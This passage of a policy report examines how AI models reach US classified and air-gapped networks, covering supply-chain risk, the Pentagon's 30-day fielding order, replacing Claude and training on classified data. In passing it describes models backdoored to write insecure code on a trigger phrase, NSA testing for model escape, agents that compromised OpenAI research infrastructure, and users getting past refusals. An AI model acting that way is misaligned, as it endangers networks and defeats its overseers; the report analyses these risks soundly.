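A facility that waited six weeks before importing new versions would have avoided this attack. Under Iron Bank's rules, by contrast, contributors are supposed to submit updates no later than the day of their public release. Waiting gives outsiders time to discover malicious code, while prompt updates fix flaws that attackers already know about. A facility could reasonably install urgent security fixes at once and delay all other updates. Livermore's operating system can get urgent fixes quickly. Red Hat,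 which supplies the software it is based on, says that patches for newly discovered flaws can usually be applied within a day.

An air gap would also have blocked the XZ backdoor because an outside attacker could not have connected to the machine to use it. But malicious code can do damage without a connection, for example by deleting files or quietly changing results. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn't Remove the Supply Chain* argues that isolation controls how software gets in but not what it contains. Sonatype sells tools for checking software, but the argument is sound.

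### Open-weight models as imported software

The weights of an AI model must cross the air gap like any other software, but their size and file format can cause additional problems. A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight would fill the one terabyte that Livermore's one-way link can hold, so the tape system, which can hold three terabytes, might be a better choice. Some model files can also run code when a program opens them. Reviewers can avoid that risk by accepting only formats that store nothing but numbers and basic descriptions.

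Checking how a model will behave is much harder. A developer could train one to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and no scanner can reliably find such a trigger in the weights. Testing helps, but the testers may never try the right phrase. A national security user therefore has to partly trust the developer.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which makes them hard to get approved. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to keep its systems free of AI made by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek. The act also addresses AI from other companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and permits waivers for purposes such as research and testing. Even if a model is not banned, an official who signs an ATO for it takes personal responsibility for software from a rival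 state.

The remaining choices include OpenAI's GPT OSS, Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's open models. GPT OSS and Nemotron already had Pentagon approval for sensitive unclassified work in AWS's government cloud. In May 2026, the Pentagon also cleared Nvidia, Reflection, an American startup that develops open-weight models, and six other companies for its classified networks, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026).

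Losing the Chinese models affects researchers more than users. An analyst who wants the best assistant can use a closed American model if its maker agrees to install it, but a researcher who wants to change a model's weights or study how it works usually needs an open-weight one. Open-weight models already trail the best closed models, and a team that cannot use the Chinese ones will be further behind.

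A model's country of origin can also be unclear. An American company can fine-tune a Chinese model and release the result under its own name. A component list for a model would need to include the model it was built from, as an SBOM lists the packages inside a program.

### Coding assistants on classified networks

A team behind an air gap needs its own copy of any AI coding assistant it uses. At each step, the assistant sends its model the code it is working on and the output of its last command. Even if the network had an outside connection, using a model hosted elsewhere could send secrets to computers not approved to hold them.

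Coding agents install packages, so they need a mirror too. If the mirror lacks the version an agent suggests, the agent has to find another solution or ask a person to import it. Models sometimes invent package names, and attackers have an incentive to publish malicious packages under those names. A mirror that contains only reviewed packages is safer in this respect than the public internet.

Finding enough chips to run the assistants could be a larger obstacle than the software. At the OpenAI median of $600 of agent computing per researcher per day, a team of 300 would use $180,000 a day. A classified facility could not use outside capacity when demand rose.

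Models that can write code have been on classified networks since Microsoft's GPT-4 system went live in 2024. In May 2026, the Pentagon cleared eight companies for IL6 and IL7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Oracle and AWS. Breaking Defense (2026) describes IL7 as a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Anthropic is not on the list, so a team that uses Claude on the open network may need a different assistant on these networks.

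The Pentagon also wants to make its general AI service, GenAI.mil, available on classified networks. More than 1.3 million people had used the unclassified version by May 2026. Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon AI official, told reporters that the department planned to add more models at IL6 and IL7, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

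Programmers may still lack a working coding agent after officials approve a model. A chatbot can suggest code for someone to copy, but an agent needs permission to read a project, change its files and run programs, and an official must accept the further risk of each permission. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved procedures for this kind of work that took effect on September 8, 2026.

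The closest public example of an agent at a classified facility is URSA, on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer. There is much less public evidence that programmers on classified networks use coding agents daily, as programmers at private labs do. If they do not, the gap in loop time between the two will be much larger than package delays alone would suggest.

Good agents inside the air gap could also reduce those delays. An agent can read a failed build, list everything that is missing and prepare one complete request instead of several. When the missing package is small, the agent may be able to write a replacement in minutes. The team would avoid the transfer but would have to review and maintain the new code.

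## The Pentagon's order to field new models within 30 days

Much of the delay in bringing software onto a classified network comes from reviews and approvals, and a senior enough official can order people to shorten or skip many of them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried this for AI models in an AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department could not keep using models that were months or years old, and he ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the latest models could be in use within 30 days of public release.

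Even full compliance would not keep military users up to date. If a lab releases a frontier model every 49 days and each takes 30 days to arrive, users have the newest model only 39% of the time. But 30 days would be much faster than the 415 days GPT-4 took to reach Microsoft's Top Secret cloud.

### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth made the 30-day schedule a primary criterion for buying future models. This gives companies a reason to do their part of the work early, such as repackaging a model to run offline. It doesn't speed up the officials who test and approve the model, so the memo has separate orders for them.

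One approach is to speed up ATO reciprocity, in which an official deciding whether to approve a system relies on tests another official has already accepted. Reciprocity can save months when several agencies want the same product, but a cautious official may still ask for more evidence.

Hegseth also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive any requirement that does not come from a law, so it can waive many of the Pentagon's own security procedures. It cannot waive the Atomic Energy Act, and a Pentagon board presumably cannot waive a president's executive order on classification or the intelligence agencies' rules for approving computer systems. The board may therefore be of little help with a Top Secret intelligence network.

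A monthly meeting is also slow compared with a 30-day limit. A project that runs into a problem will wait about 15 days on average for the next meeting, half the time allowed, unless officials settle it sooner.

The memo does not define "deployed" or specify which networks the rule covers. A company could argue that it had complied once a model was available in one classified cloud, even if no military unit had permission to use it. The memo sets no penalty for missing the 30-day deadline, but it requires monthly reports to the Deputy Secretary on deployment speed for seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil.

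### From public release to a classified user

Before anyone can use a new model on a classified network, its maker needs a contract, someone has to repackage the model for offline use, and the facility needs enough chips to run it. The model then has to undergo security testing and receive an authorization to operate (ATO). Someone also has to carry it across the air gap, which is usually the quickest step. Some of this work can happen in parallel.

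Google's experience with Gemini suggests that the contract can take longer than the engineering. In October 2024, Google promised a version of Gemini for classified environments by early 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Google announces AI offering for classified environments* (2024). Google's air-gapped cloud received IL6 approval in May 2025, and Gemini became generally available on it that August, as SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported. But Google seems to have signed a deal for the Pentagon's classified work only in late April 2026, about eight months later. KSL's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, a Reuters story, attributes this to an unnamed source.

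A product can also age while the company waits for a contract. Google Cloud's undated notice *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.14.12 hotfixes* adds billing for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model released in 2025. If the Pentagon had started with that model in spring 2026, the model would have been roughly a year old. But a single contract can cover later versions, so most of this delay should occur only once per company.

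A lack of hardware can delay a model even after the contract is ready and a board has waived the paperwork. Google and the Pentagon discussed adding racks of graphics processors to Google's air-gapped cloud and putting Google's own AI chips inside accredited classified sites for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*.

In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defense official who took part in security tests called preparing a frontier model for GenAI.mil "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) builds the environment in which the model runs, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

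### How long approval takes

Most of the public figures on approval times come from companies. Newer AI suppliers told Reuters that the military had cut the time to bring them onto Secret and Top Secret networks from 18 months or more to less than three months, KSL reports. Microsoft also spent 18 months on its first GPT-4 system, and Second Front's customer needed nearly 12 months for an application at IL6. None of these figures is for the ATO alone. The companies also did not say when they started counting, and a company that starts only after it has a contract will report a shorter time.

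Reuters reports that the improvement came after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which began seven weeks after Hegseth's memo. The memo may have helped, but by then officials also urgently needed to replace a model that the military was using every day.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. About three months later, in August, Microsoft announced that its Azure OpenAI service, which offers OpenAI's models to Azure customers, had approval under FedRAMP High, the government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services. The approval included GPT-4o. The service received approval for Top Secret work on January 16, 2025, according to Microsoft (2025), and DISA approved it for Secret data in early February, according to a later post by Microsoft (2025).

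The Top Secret approval therefore came about three weeks before the Secret one, so the sensitivity of the data did not determine the length of the wait. Top Secret approval came under the intelligence agencies' directive, while DISA handled Secret approval under the Pentagon's separate IL6 rules. Reciprocity between the two systems could have saved some of this time, since Microsoft was offering much the same service on both networks.

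The Pentagon has recently tried to reduce repeated reviews through reforms such as the Software Fast Track effort. In September 2025, it announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, an approval process that relies more on automated monitoring of running systems and less on a large review every few years. The 2026 memo added faster reciprocity and the Barrier Removal Board.

For AI, the most important question about these reforms is whether each new version of a model needs a new approval. Suppose three companies each release a frontier model every 49 days, or about 22 models a year in total. If each review takes 90 days, officials will have five or six models under review at any moment, compared with about two if each review takes 30 days. Officials could instead give a single approval to the process for testing and installing new versions, then check that staff follow it. This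 is much closer to how a private company releases software.

### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as its only model. The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It is approved only for unclassified information, at Impact Level 5 (IL5).

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9, 2026 that ChatGPT would join the portal. In June, the company expected to be ready in "early July", according to Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (2026). The military version, ChatGPT Mil, arrived on August 31, about eight weeks later than expected and 203 days after the announcement.

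xAI's Grok arrived on the same day, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). xAI is now part of SpaceX. Grok took almost nine months to arrive after the Pentagon signed an agreement for it, around the time GenAI.mil opened. The shared date suggests that both companies may have been waiting for the same change to the portal or the same group of testers, though officials have not said so.

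Both companies were new to the portal, so these waits are closer to set-up time than to delays in fielding new models. They don't strictly violate the 30-day rule, which concerns new models. The time GenAI.mil takes to get the next version of ChatGPT will be a better test.

GenAI.mil holds no classified data, so classification cannot explain the 203 days. A defense official told Nextgov/FCW that even sensitive unclassified information required an environment separate from the commercial product. The team had to find computing power, keep track of users with different permissions, and prepare the data the model would use. It also had to plan for more than three million potential users.

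The model itself was probably not the main obstacle either. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was available in Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds before OpenAI announced its plans for the Pentagon's unclassified portal, and more than seven months before ChatGPT reached that portal. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft was offering a model that agencies could build into their own software, while ChatGPT Mil is a complete product with file storage, shared projects and custom assistants.

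Some users still get much less from the portal than from a commercial AI service. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's estimate that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software, build agents with it or use it inside an email inbox. In July, the Pentagon was training sailors to build AI agents, so other users may have had more access.

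### Model lag on classified networks

The table includes the models for which both dates are public or can be narrowed to a useful range. It uses the date a provider or laboratory made the model available, which may be before most users could work with it.

| Model | Public release | Classified availability | Model lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | Microsoft Top Secret, May 2, 2024 | 415 |
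| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Microsoft Top Secret, January 16, 2025 | 248 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | AWS Top Secret, January 13, 2025 | 207 (or 83 for the upgraded version) |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | Los Alamos, between August 1 and August 28, 2025 | 107 to 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, government version | September 29, 2025 | AWS Secret, November 22, 2025 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | Microsoft Secret and Top Secret, by January 15, 2026 | At most 35 |

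The last row comes from Microsoft's *Announcing GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government*, which was public by January 15. It may be the same announcement that C# Corner's *Microsoft Advances AI Capabilities in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) dates to January. If so, the lag was 21 to 35 days, and Microsoft may already have met the 30-day target.

Hegseth's memo cannot have caused the 35-day lag, because he signed it on January 9, at most six days before GPT-5.2 became available, and Microsoft must have done most of the work before then. The lag had been falling for two years as companies built classified services that could take a new model without a new construction project. Thirty-five days is shorter than the 49 days between a leading lab's releases, so for the first time in the table, some classified users could have had a lab's newest model for part of each cycle.

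Companies have more reason to announce a fast delivery than a slow one, so the typical lag is probably longer than the recent rows suggest.

Availability in a cloud also does not mean the military is using a model. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* described Claude as the only model available in the military's classified systems. Fortune (2026) says, more cautiously, that it was one of the few approved. Yet Microsoft had been offering OpenAI's models at both Secret and Top Secret since early 2025. One explanation is that a military program still needed its own contract and ATO, and had to connect the model to the software its staff used. Intelligence agencies may also have been using Microsoft's service without saying so.

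The lag since the memo is harder to measure. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks, but it did not say when the models would be available. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies had still not finished their contracts (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). By September, military users had newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok, but the account Michael gave reporters did not include the version numbers or start dates that anyone outside the government would need to calculate a model lag.

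### Replacing Claude

The military's removal of Claude from its classified networks gives another measure of speed, how long it takes to switch suppliers. Hegseth's memo required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, that a district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August 2026, and that an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September.

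Claude had reached these networks quickly because Palantir already had software approved for Secret data and running on Amazon's cloud. Under their 2024 deal, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon offered Claude inside that software, so Anthropic did not have to build its own classified service. The best-known system to use Claude was Maven, a Palantir platform that helps the military sort and analyze intelligence.

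This route also made Claude difficult to remove. Engineers write an AI system's instructions to suit the strengths and behavior of a particular model. To replace that model, they must connect the software to a new one, rewrite many of the instructions, and test whether the results are still good enough. Steps that rely on a fixed output format can fail if the new model arranges its answers differently. Programs may also need to update their ATOs and retrain their staff. The Pentagon has not published a list of what it had to rebuild, but a senior official told Axios before the order that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* later called the work painstaking.

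On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, 2026). OpenAI agreed the same day to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). More than three months later, the Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

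On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reports that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, Maven's users had a replacement within about four and a half months of the order.

The Pentagon missed its first deadline. It had planned to remove all of Anthropic's products by the end of August, but the number of systems that contained Claude delayed the work, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on the BBC's reporting. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools, in a story that Prensa Libre also published as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The last system may have switched a few days earlier, so the Pentagon either met its revised target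 or came very close.

The whole change took about 220 days, long enough for a leading lab to make four frontier releases. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was better than the alternatives, so some of that time was not due to security or engineering. Michael says that Maven's users now like the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and find Grok much faster. But he was defending a decision the Pentagon had already made, and the comparison may have been between a recent ChatGPT and an older Claude.

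Hegseth's memo may make the next switch easier. It requires program managers to buy AI systems with standard connections, so that another company can replace a part without the main contractor's help. The systems that contained Claude were mostly in place before that order. The Pentagon also now has several suppliers on its classified networks, so its staff can move to a model already there if it loses one.

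Moving to a new version of the same company's model should take much less than 220 days, since the contract and connections can stay the same. But engineers still have to check that the software works with it. A model could arrive within 30 days and remain unused for months while each program finishes its own tests.

### Which delays to remove

If most of the lag is paperwork, the Pentagon can remove it with little loss. The best evidence for this view is that the time to bring in a new company apparently fell from 18 months to three without any new technology for crossing an air gap. Gemini's eight-month wait for a contract did not make it safer. Delay also leaves analysts using a worse model or doing the work more slowly by hand. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model may not behave quite as its users intend.

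The argument for taking longer is that mistakes are harder to correct behind an air gap. If a public model starts giving dangerous answers, its maker can change or withdraw it within hours. On a classified network, the maker may not hear about the problem, and any fix needs its own review and transfer. A month may also be too short for outsiders to find a hidden flaw. The XZ Utils backdoor went unnoticed for five weeks, so a facility that always installed new versions within 30 days would have imported it.

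This concern grows as models gain permission to act. A model that summarizes documents can mislead an analyst, but an agent that can run programs may also damage a network or expose its data. OpenAI shut down part of its own research infrastructure in July 2026 after agents compromised it. The NSA's search for ways a model could escape its environment would be a poor check to waive.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the current testing is useful. The Pentagon has not said which faults its months of work on ChatGPT Mil uncovered. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, criticizes the department for expanding its use of AI while releasing no meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse, or about how it uses the tools. Reciprocity could replace the tests if they mostly repeated another agency's work, but the eight-week delay was probably worthwhile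 if they found ways to steal data.

The Pentagon could meet the 30-day target without shortening its tests by starting them earlier. A lab usually has a nearly finished model weeks before its public release and could give government testers access then, so a 60-day test might begin 30 days before release. The lab would have to trust the testers with an unreleased product, and the testers would have to repeat some of their work if the model changed at the last minute. The Pentagon could also give each new model to a small group of users first, without letting it act on other systems, and keep the previous model running in case it has to switch back.

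## Training models on classified data

A model on a classified network can answer questions about secret documents without being trained on them if other software retrieves the documents for it. Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, has a chat tool called Terrier that helps weapons researchers find information in historic documents on its classified network.

Training a model on classified documents changes its weights. This can teach the model a specialist vocabulary, or patterns spread across far more text than fits in one prompt. But the weights may then contain secrets, which creates problems that a facility running an ordinary model doesn't have.

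### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in an accredited data center, using a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models performed after training on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

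Earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* named OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants because both had recently signed agreements with the Pentagon.

There is no public sign that this training has begun. The May 1 agreements were for using AI on classified systems, according to Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026). In September, Vincent described the models that had just joined GenAI.mil as "military-tuned". TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* calls them ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. GenAI.mil is approved only for unclassified information, so the Pentagon could not properly offer a model there that had been trained on classified data. "Tuned"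 could mean extra training on unclassified military documents, or just different instructions and settings.

Developers can also train a specialized model on an open network and carry it into a classified facility. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory trained a two-billion-parameter model for secure government work using open datasets and tools, according to Open Source For You's *Hugging Face Open Source Stack Fuels Johns Hopkins APL’s Defence AI Push* (2026). Scale AI fine-tuned a larger one, Defense Llama, from Meta's Llama 3. By November 2024, military and intelligence staff were trying it in several classified environments, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). If the training data is unclassified, a company can use its ordinary staff and computers, but the model won't contain any classified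 information.

### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Unit 8200, part of the Israeli army's Military Intelligence Directorate, trained a language model on intercepted conversations between Palestinians, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic.

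The army set up a team to explore the technology after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but initially made little progress. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or to let the unit install the model on an offline system. Existing models also worked only with the standard Arabic of news and formal writing, while people speak in dialects on the telephone. Very little dialect speech is available on the internet, so the unit's own interceptions were the obvious source, and even calls with no intelligence value were useful for training.

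The unit also lacked people who knew how to build a large language model. It found them after October 7, 2023, when Israel mobilized its reservists, some of whom worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Israeli company AI21 Labs confirmed that some of its employees had worked on the project during reserve duty. Data collection was another obstacle, because the unit had to gather all the spoken Arabic text it had ever held into one place, according to Arab News' *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like AI tool targeting Palestinians, says investigation*. The investigation doesn't give the model's size or the hardware, or mention a shortage of chips.

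Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, at least 19 months after ChatGPT's release. Secrecy caused some of this delay, since the unit could not send intercepted calls to a commercial service. But the project's turning point was the arrival of skilled staff, which took about 11 months. Reserve duty let Israel bring in such people quickly. An American lab would wait an average of 243 days for each new Top Secret clearance.

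It is unclear whether the army has deployed the model or how well it works, and the army declined to answer specific questions. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the unit had used highly personal information from people not suspected of any crime, and warned that the model's guesses could incriminate people.

### One model from three weapons laboratories

The US nuclear weapons laboratories have published more about their methods. In December 2025, the Sandia Lab News article *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* described Chandler, a prototype that Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore had built together over the previous year. Each laboratory has data that it cannot easily share with the others.

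The laboratories therefore use federated learning. Each trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the new weights to a central server. The server averages the three sets of weights and sends the result back for another round. The documents never leave the laboratory that holds them. Before the laboratories exchanged weights, their computing executives signed a single agreement on managing data and transferring weights.

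The laboratories started with open-weight models, mainly versions of Llama 3 with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and continued pretraining them on new text. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes tests on about 2 billion tokens, or text fragments, from scientific papers that became public after Llama 3's original training data ended. Each model was trained on the text twice.

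| Model size | Chips | Training on all the papers at once | Training on Sandia's third | Federated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 AMD MI300A | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion | 4 Nvidia H100 | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion | 64 AMD MI300A | 38 hours | 12 hours | Unfinished |

Since the three laboratories train at the same time, federated training should ideally take about as long as training on one third of the papers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it took nearly twice as long. The laboratories may have spent some of that time waiting for a shared supercomputer. These runs used public data, so secrecy did not directly cause the delay, but a project that cannot combine its data will face the same delay.

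The laboratories then installed the training software on larger classified machines, including El Capitan, and used it to train models on "proprietary" data from all three sites, according to *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson et al., 2026). The paper gives no model sizes or computing figures for these runs and doesn't say how the data was classified. But it mentions a classified portion of the work that nobody outside the weapons laboratories' facilities can reproduce, so at least some of the data was probably secret. If so, the laboratories are well ahead of the Pentagon's publicly known plan.

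The first set of laboratory data was small. Carlson puts Sandia's share at about 150 million tokens, roughly a thirteenth the size of the public test set. Si Hammond, one of the weapons program's computing directors, says the program wants a lasting ability to "train, and consistently retrain" models on its classified datasets, so more data is likely to follow.

### Debugging on public data

Besides using the public papers to measure speed, the laboratories could put them all in one place, train an ordinary model on them, and compare it with the federated one. That comparison would be difficult with data that has to stay at three sites.

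The tests also exposed many faults while outsiders could still help. Training runs on AMD chips often timed out. Torchtitan, the open-source training program from Meta that the laboratories used, was changing so quickly that staff struggled to keep a working version. Averaging the weights required holding several copies of the model in memory at once, on computers shared with other users. Each copy of the largest model took up about 130 gigabytes. Nvidia and the developers of two other federated-learning programs worked with the laboratories to fix the memory problem.

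Classified data makes this kind of help much harder to get. When a model starts giving worse answers during training, engineers usually read some of its answers and the examples it learned from. Under the Pentagon's plan, the people who know the model best would rarely be allowed to see either, so they would have to work through a cleared employee.

Engineers can debug with public data instead of classified data only when the fault occurs with both. A crash caused by a memory shortage will probably happen with any text, but a model that misreads the abbreviations in a certain type of intelligence report may make no such errors on scientific papers. Engineers can partly solve this by writing artificial reports with the same format and no classified information, although someone with a clearance has to check that they are realistic and safe to release.

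### The classification of trained weights

No published US rule specifically covers how to classify weights trained on secret data. In March, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which oversees how agencies classify and protect information, told agencies not to enter classified information into any AI system connected to an environment that isn't accredited for it. The notice does not address what happens to the weights after training.

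Rules for classified documents suggest how officials might classify a model's weights. Federal regulations require contractors who write a new document from classified sources to carry over the sources' markings and use the longest period of secrecy among them (eCFR). If officials treat weights the same way, a model trained on one Top Secret report and a million public pages will be Top Secret. The contractor Everforth ECS argues in *Securing Sensitive AI* that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification, because attackers can recover some of the data by questioning the model or studying its weights.

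An official could in principle decide that a particular model's weights reveal nothing secret. At Sandia National Laboratories, a trained classifier must review any new material in a potentially classified subject area, according to the lab's *Getting Started With Classified*. A classifier can read a report and remove a secret paragraph, but nobody can read a model's 70 billion weights that way. Testers can ask the model thousands of questions, but they might not think of the one that would reveal a secret.

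Differential privacy, a mathematical technique that adds random noise during training, could help by limiting how much any one record can affect the weights. But more noise generally makes the model less accurate, and the model may still reveal a secret that appears in many records. Kotevska and colleagues note that researchers have shown recent improvements to the technique only in controlled settings, and list measuring how much shared weights reveal as an unsolved problem for large systems. Until someone solves it, the cautious choice is to give the weights the highest classification of anything in the training data.

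That choice affects daily work because a training run saves many intermediate copies of the weights. Each copy, and any disk that had held one, would be as secret as the final model, so a researcher could not take a promising copy to an open network for a quick comparison.

### Users with different clearances

Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive information into compartments, and someone cleared for one may not be allowed to see another. Document search software can enforce these limits, but training mixes all the data into the same weights, so there is no simple way to disable what the model learned from a particular compartment.

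Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that a single model used by the whole department could reveal information to people without the right clearance, Engadget reports. Developers can train a model to refuse certain questions, but users often find ways around these refusals.

The safest approach is to limit a model to users who are cleared for everything in its training data, which can exclude nearly everyone. Suppose an agency has 10,000 analysts and four compartments, and each analyst has a 50% chance of being cleared for each one. A model trained on all four could serve only about 625 of them. Training a separate model for each combination of compartments would serve everyone, but four compartments have 15 combinations and ten have 1,023. An agency would need models only for the combinations its staff hold, but it would have to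 train, test and update each one.

Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a larger model behaves, might reduce this work. An agency could keep one unclassified base model, train one adapter for each compartment, and load only the adapters a user is cleared for. But adapters trained separately can interfere with each other. They also would not learn connections between compartments, and learning those connections may be the main reason for combining the data.

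The weapons laboratories face a similar problem, because the averaged weights may reveal some of the contents of documents kept at one site. The laboratories control what they release and have an agreement on sharing weights, but anyone who uses the model still needs to be cleared for whatever the weights might reveal.

### Keeping a trained model up to date

If the weights are classified, the company that made the original model cannot use them in its commercial products. It cannot use just the changes to the weights either, since those changes come from training on the classified data. The company may still benefit from better training software or from methods it tested on public data. But it learns less from a classified project than from an ordinary customer, which may make it harder to get its best engineers to work on the project.

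The classified version also does not get the public model's later improvements. Fine-tuning changes one model's weights, so its results usually cannot be copied into a new model with a different design. The Pentagon would have to repeat the training each time it wanted to move to a newer model.

If a new model takes 30 days to reach a classified network and another 30 to be trained and tested on classified data, the military version would be ready 60 days after the public release. A company that releases a frontier model every 49 days would already have released its next one. The Pentagon would have to decide whether what the older model learned from classified data was worth more than the improvements in the newer one.

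Repeating the training should be much faster than the first run. Staff can reuse the cleaned data, training code and tests, so the second run may need little more than computing time. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens would take 38 hours, a small part of the delay. The larger risk is that officials would require a full new review of every version.

### How these projects compare with frontier pretraining

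No government or company has publicly reported pretraining a frontier-scale model inside an air gap. The known projects are much smaller than Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, which is no longer at the frontier.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. The table assumes that Unit 8200's 100 billion words are about 150 billion tokens and that its model was trained on them once.

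| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Share of Llama 3's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Llama 3 model | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 100% |
| Unit 8200's Arabic model | Not public | About 150 billion | 0.2%, if it had 70 billion parameters |
| Weapons laboratories' public-data test | 70 billion | 2 billion, read twice | 0.005% |
| Sandia's share of the laboratories' own data | Not public | 150 million | 0.0003%, if a 70-billion-parameter model read it twice |

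Unit 8200's 100 billion words look equally small against a broader estimate. INSS (2025), an Israeli security institute, estimates that a large language model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of words, so Unit 8200's data would be at most about 1% of that.

Kotevska and colleagues call their work "frontier-scale", which fairly describes the supercomputers but not the training runs they report. Starting from an existing model is a sensible way to use a small amount of secret data. A model trained only on Sandia's 150 million tokens would barely learn to write, while Llama's training already covers English and much of physics.

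A classified pretraining run could happen without the public knowing, and at least one classified machine, El Capitan, has enough chips for a large one. In Carlson's test, each AMD chip processed 638 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model. If all 44,000 of El Capitan's chips worked as efficiently on a model the size of the largest Llama 3, they could train it on the same 15 trillion tokens in about 36 days. At half that efficiency, the run would take about 10 weeks.

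That estimate is optimistic because the test used only 64 chips, and larger runs lose more time to communication and broken parts. Meta has reported using Torchtitan on about 4,000 chips, less than a tenth of El Capitan's total. The laboratory would also have to stop most of its weapons simulations during the run. Still, the weapons program already owns a classified machine roughly powerful enough to repeat a frontier pretraining run from 2024. The program would also need a team that knew how to prepare the data and keep the run stable, knowledge of the kind Unit 8200 lacked until its reservists arrived.

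## The SL5 draft standard: a whole AI lab designed around an air gap

A lab might also move behind an air gap to stop a foreign state from stealing or sabotaging its models, even if it had trained them entirely on public data. The government would not have classified anything in such a lab, so the lab could set many of its own rules. The SL5 draft standard, the most detailed public design, is meant to provide strong security without giving up fast research. It helps separate the delays caused by an air gap from those caused by government procedures.

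### Five levels of protection

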